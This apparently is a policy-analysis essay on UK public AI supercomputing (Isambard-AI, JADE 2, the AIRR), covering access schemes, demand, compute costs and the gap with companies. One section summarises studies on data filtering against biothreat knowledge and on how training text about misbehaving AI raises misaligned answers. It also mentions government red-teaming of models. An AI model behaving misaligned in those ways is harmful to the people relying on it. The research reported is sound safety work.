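| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Projects in priority sciences |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | – | Start-ups backed by a government fund |
| AI Security Institute | – | – | The institute's own staff and projects |

Comparing hours alone understates the compute in a Gateway award. If a GH200 reaches 30% of its peak speed and a V100 reached 20%, the GH200 does about twelve times as much work per hour. The award's 10,000 hours would then equal roughly 20 years of an average JADE 2 user's share. They would also be about enough for one training run of 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which some abilities first appeared in Google's LaMDA models.

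The Gateway application process is also simpler than that of the old national calls. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of the delivery team reviews each proposal, and successful applicants should get access about a month after submitting. First-time users have priority. When there aren't enough hours for all the good applications, UKRI chooses among them partly by lottery.

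Large awards are more selective. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Earlier UKRI calls also set a range of hours per project, from 200,000 to 1 million in one and from 50,000 to 150,000 in another.

AI safety was not a priority area in the 2026 call, which listed engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A safety group could have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which covered new algorithms, but assessors scored each proposal partly on how well it matched a priority area. UKRI explicitly listed safety-related work only in its guidance for Gateway awards, which are too small to train more than a modest model. That guidance includes algorithms that resist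 attack, explain their decisions or detect bias as suitable topics. The result is a mild version of the old pressure toward small experiments, caused by policy instead of a lack of chips.

The government did set aside computing capacity for safety, outside the universities. DSIT guaranteed dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but gave no percentage in its roadmap. The institute decides how to use its hours, and the uses DSIT listed include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analysing risks from the most advanced systems. University researchers may share in this access by working with the institute. A count of British safety experiments on Isambard-AI would therefore mix academic and government work, and the government work could grow a great deal without any professor moving into safety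 research.

### Demand in late 2026

Two accounts of demand appear to disagree. University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* (July 2026) reports about 1,000 projects, more than 4,000 users and oversubscription in every call for access. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation by London Economics, which found that capacity had been enough to meet demand in the period it studied, but that demand was beginning to look constrained, particularly as government-backed start-ups received time.

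Oversubscription and idle hours can coexist, because a call with a fixed budget can attract too many applications even when the machine as a whole is not full. The evaluation also covered only the set-up and early operation. Bristol runs the machine, so it has some interest in showing that it is full. But oversubscription is consistent with UKRI's arrangements for rationing, including the lottery and the warning that each fortnight's Gateway awards depend on how busy the machines are.

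The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said demand had been "pent up". This supports the view that researchers had wanted more compute than they could get, but it doesn't show for how long. Many of the 4,000 users may have become interested in AI only after ChatGPT, and free computing time on a powerful machine attracts people who would never have paid for it.

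Universities were the heaviest users in the London Economics evaluation, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. If Isambard-AI's 4,000 users shared all of its hours for a year equally, each would get at most 12,000 GPU-hours, which is twice JADE 2's average in hours and more than twenty times as much computation. DSIT wrote in 2025 that oversubscription led researchers to look elsewhere or "limit their ambition". This is close to the scarcity claim, but DSIT gave no example of a project that shrank for this reason.

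Forecasts of future demand need more caution. Salmon reports that Technopolis put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national programmes met around 15% of current demand. But 15% of 33 billion is 5 billion hours, about a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, so the two estimates can't both describe the same demand. Perhaps the 15% reflects shares reported by survey respondents, who were disproportionately users of national machines.

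### Safety experiments on billions of parameters

The University of Bristol lists strengthening the safety and security of AI systems among Isambard-AI's uses but doesn't name a project. Two recent papers with British connections show what had become feasible. In both, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with deliberate changes to the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) came from EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, and Yarin Gal of Oxford was a co-author. The team filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so filtering is only a partial defence.

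*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), led by researchers at Geodesic Research, a small non-profit, tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers in the team's tests from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

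No British university group could comfortably have run such experiments on JADE 2. Training each version of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. On V100s, that is 230,000 GPU-hours, equal to the yearly shares of 38 average users. The same run takes about 19,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, so the smallest AI Open Access award would cover two versions and a Gateway award would cover half of one.

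A British author on a paper does not prove, however, that the model was trained on a British public machine. EleutherAI had earlier relied on a cloud company for its GPUs. A single run of this size would take about 61,000 hours on A100s, which would cost about £34,000 at Cambridge's 2021 rate of £0.55 an hour, an amount a charity or company could pay.

Non-profits and a government institute, rather than ordinary university departments working alone, led the work on these two papers. The institute was barely an idea before 2023. New organisations may therefore explain as much of this work as new machines do.

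### The gap with companies

Britain's public machines grew a lot, but companies' machines grew faster. In 2022 Meta had about 22 times as many A100s as the panel counted in Britain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 310 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because they involve different companies and OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers. The ratio for electricity is similar. Isambard-AI's chips draw at most 660 watts each, or 3.6 megawatts in all, and DSIT wrote that several countries were building AI campuses of more than a gigawatt, nearly 300 times as much.

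Frontier-scale training runs have also moved further out of reach. If the largest runs kept doubling in compute every six months from PaLM's level in April 2022, the frontier threshold was about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP when the AIRR opened in July 2025. All of Isambard-AI would have needed about five and a half months to reach it, slightly less than JADE 2 would have needed to reach the 2022 threshold. On the same trend, the threshold was about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP by October 2026, and Isambard-AI would have needed two and a half years.

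The government expects the relative gap to widen. DSIT plans to increase the AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030 but predicts that demand for compute at the frontier will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. One large addition, a £750 million national AI supercomputer described in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, is due to start operating in 2030.

For much safety research, the absolute gain matters more. Testing whether filtered data makes a model safer requires a model large enough to show the effect, and 6.9 billion parameters was enough for the two papers above. Retraining the most capable model in the world, however, is further out of reach than it was in 2022.

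### What else changed

Open-weight models improved quickly after Meta released LLaMA in 2023. A British academic could download a capable model and fine-tune it on a few GPUs, so British papers on larger models would probably have become more common even if JADE 2 had never been replaced. Hao and colleagues measured a worldwide surge in papers on foundation models that came before the AIRR opened.

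In April 2023 the government also announced £100 million for a taskforce on safe AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. That taskforce became the AI Security Institute. *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to explore providing up to £5 million of compute to an Oxford laboratory. That is about what JADE 2 cost, and it would go to a single group.

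The third change was that many more students and academics wanted to work on the safety of language models after ChatGPT, and more of them would have chosen large models because of their subject alone. A simple comparison of British safety papers before and after July 2025 would attribute all three changes to the machines.

Comparing types of experiment would help separate the effect of new compute from that of better open weights. These weights make fine-tuning and interpretability easier, but they do little for a researcher who wants to change a model's original training data. If, after the AIRR opened, British universities published more papers that required changing the original training data, and the number grew faster than in countries without a similar new machine, compute would be the most likely cause. Safety funding could still produce the same pattern by paying for cloud time.

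UKRI's lottery offers a cleaner test of how a lack of compute affects research, because when it chooses at random between applications that assessors rated alike, the winners and losers should differ only in whether they got the compute hours. Researchers could follow both groups for two years and see whether the losers dropped their experiments, shrank them or found GPUs elsewhere. Losers can apply again, which would blur the difference between the groups, and Gateway awards may be too small to change anyone's research. The large awards would be more informative, but there are few of them. The test would also miss anyone who never applied.
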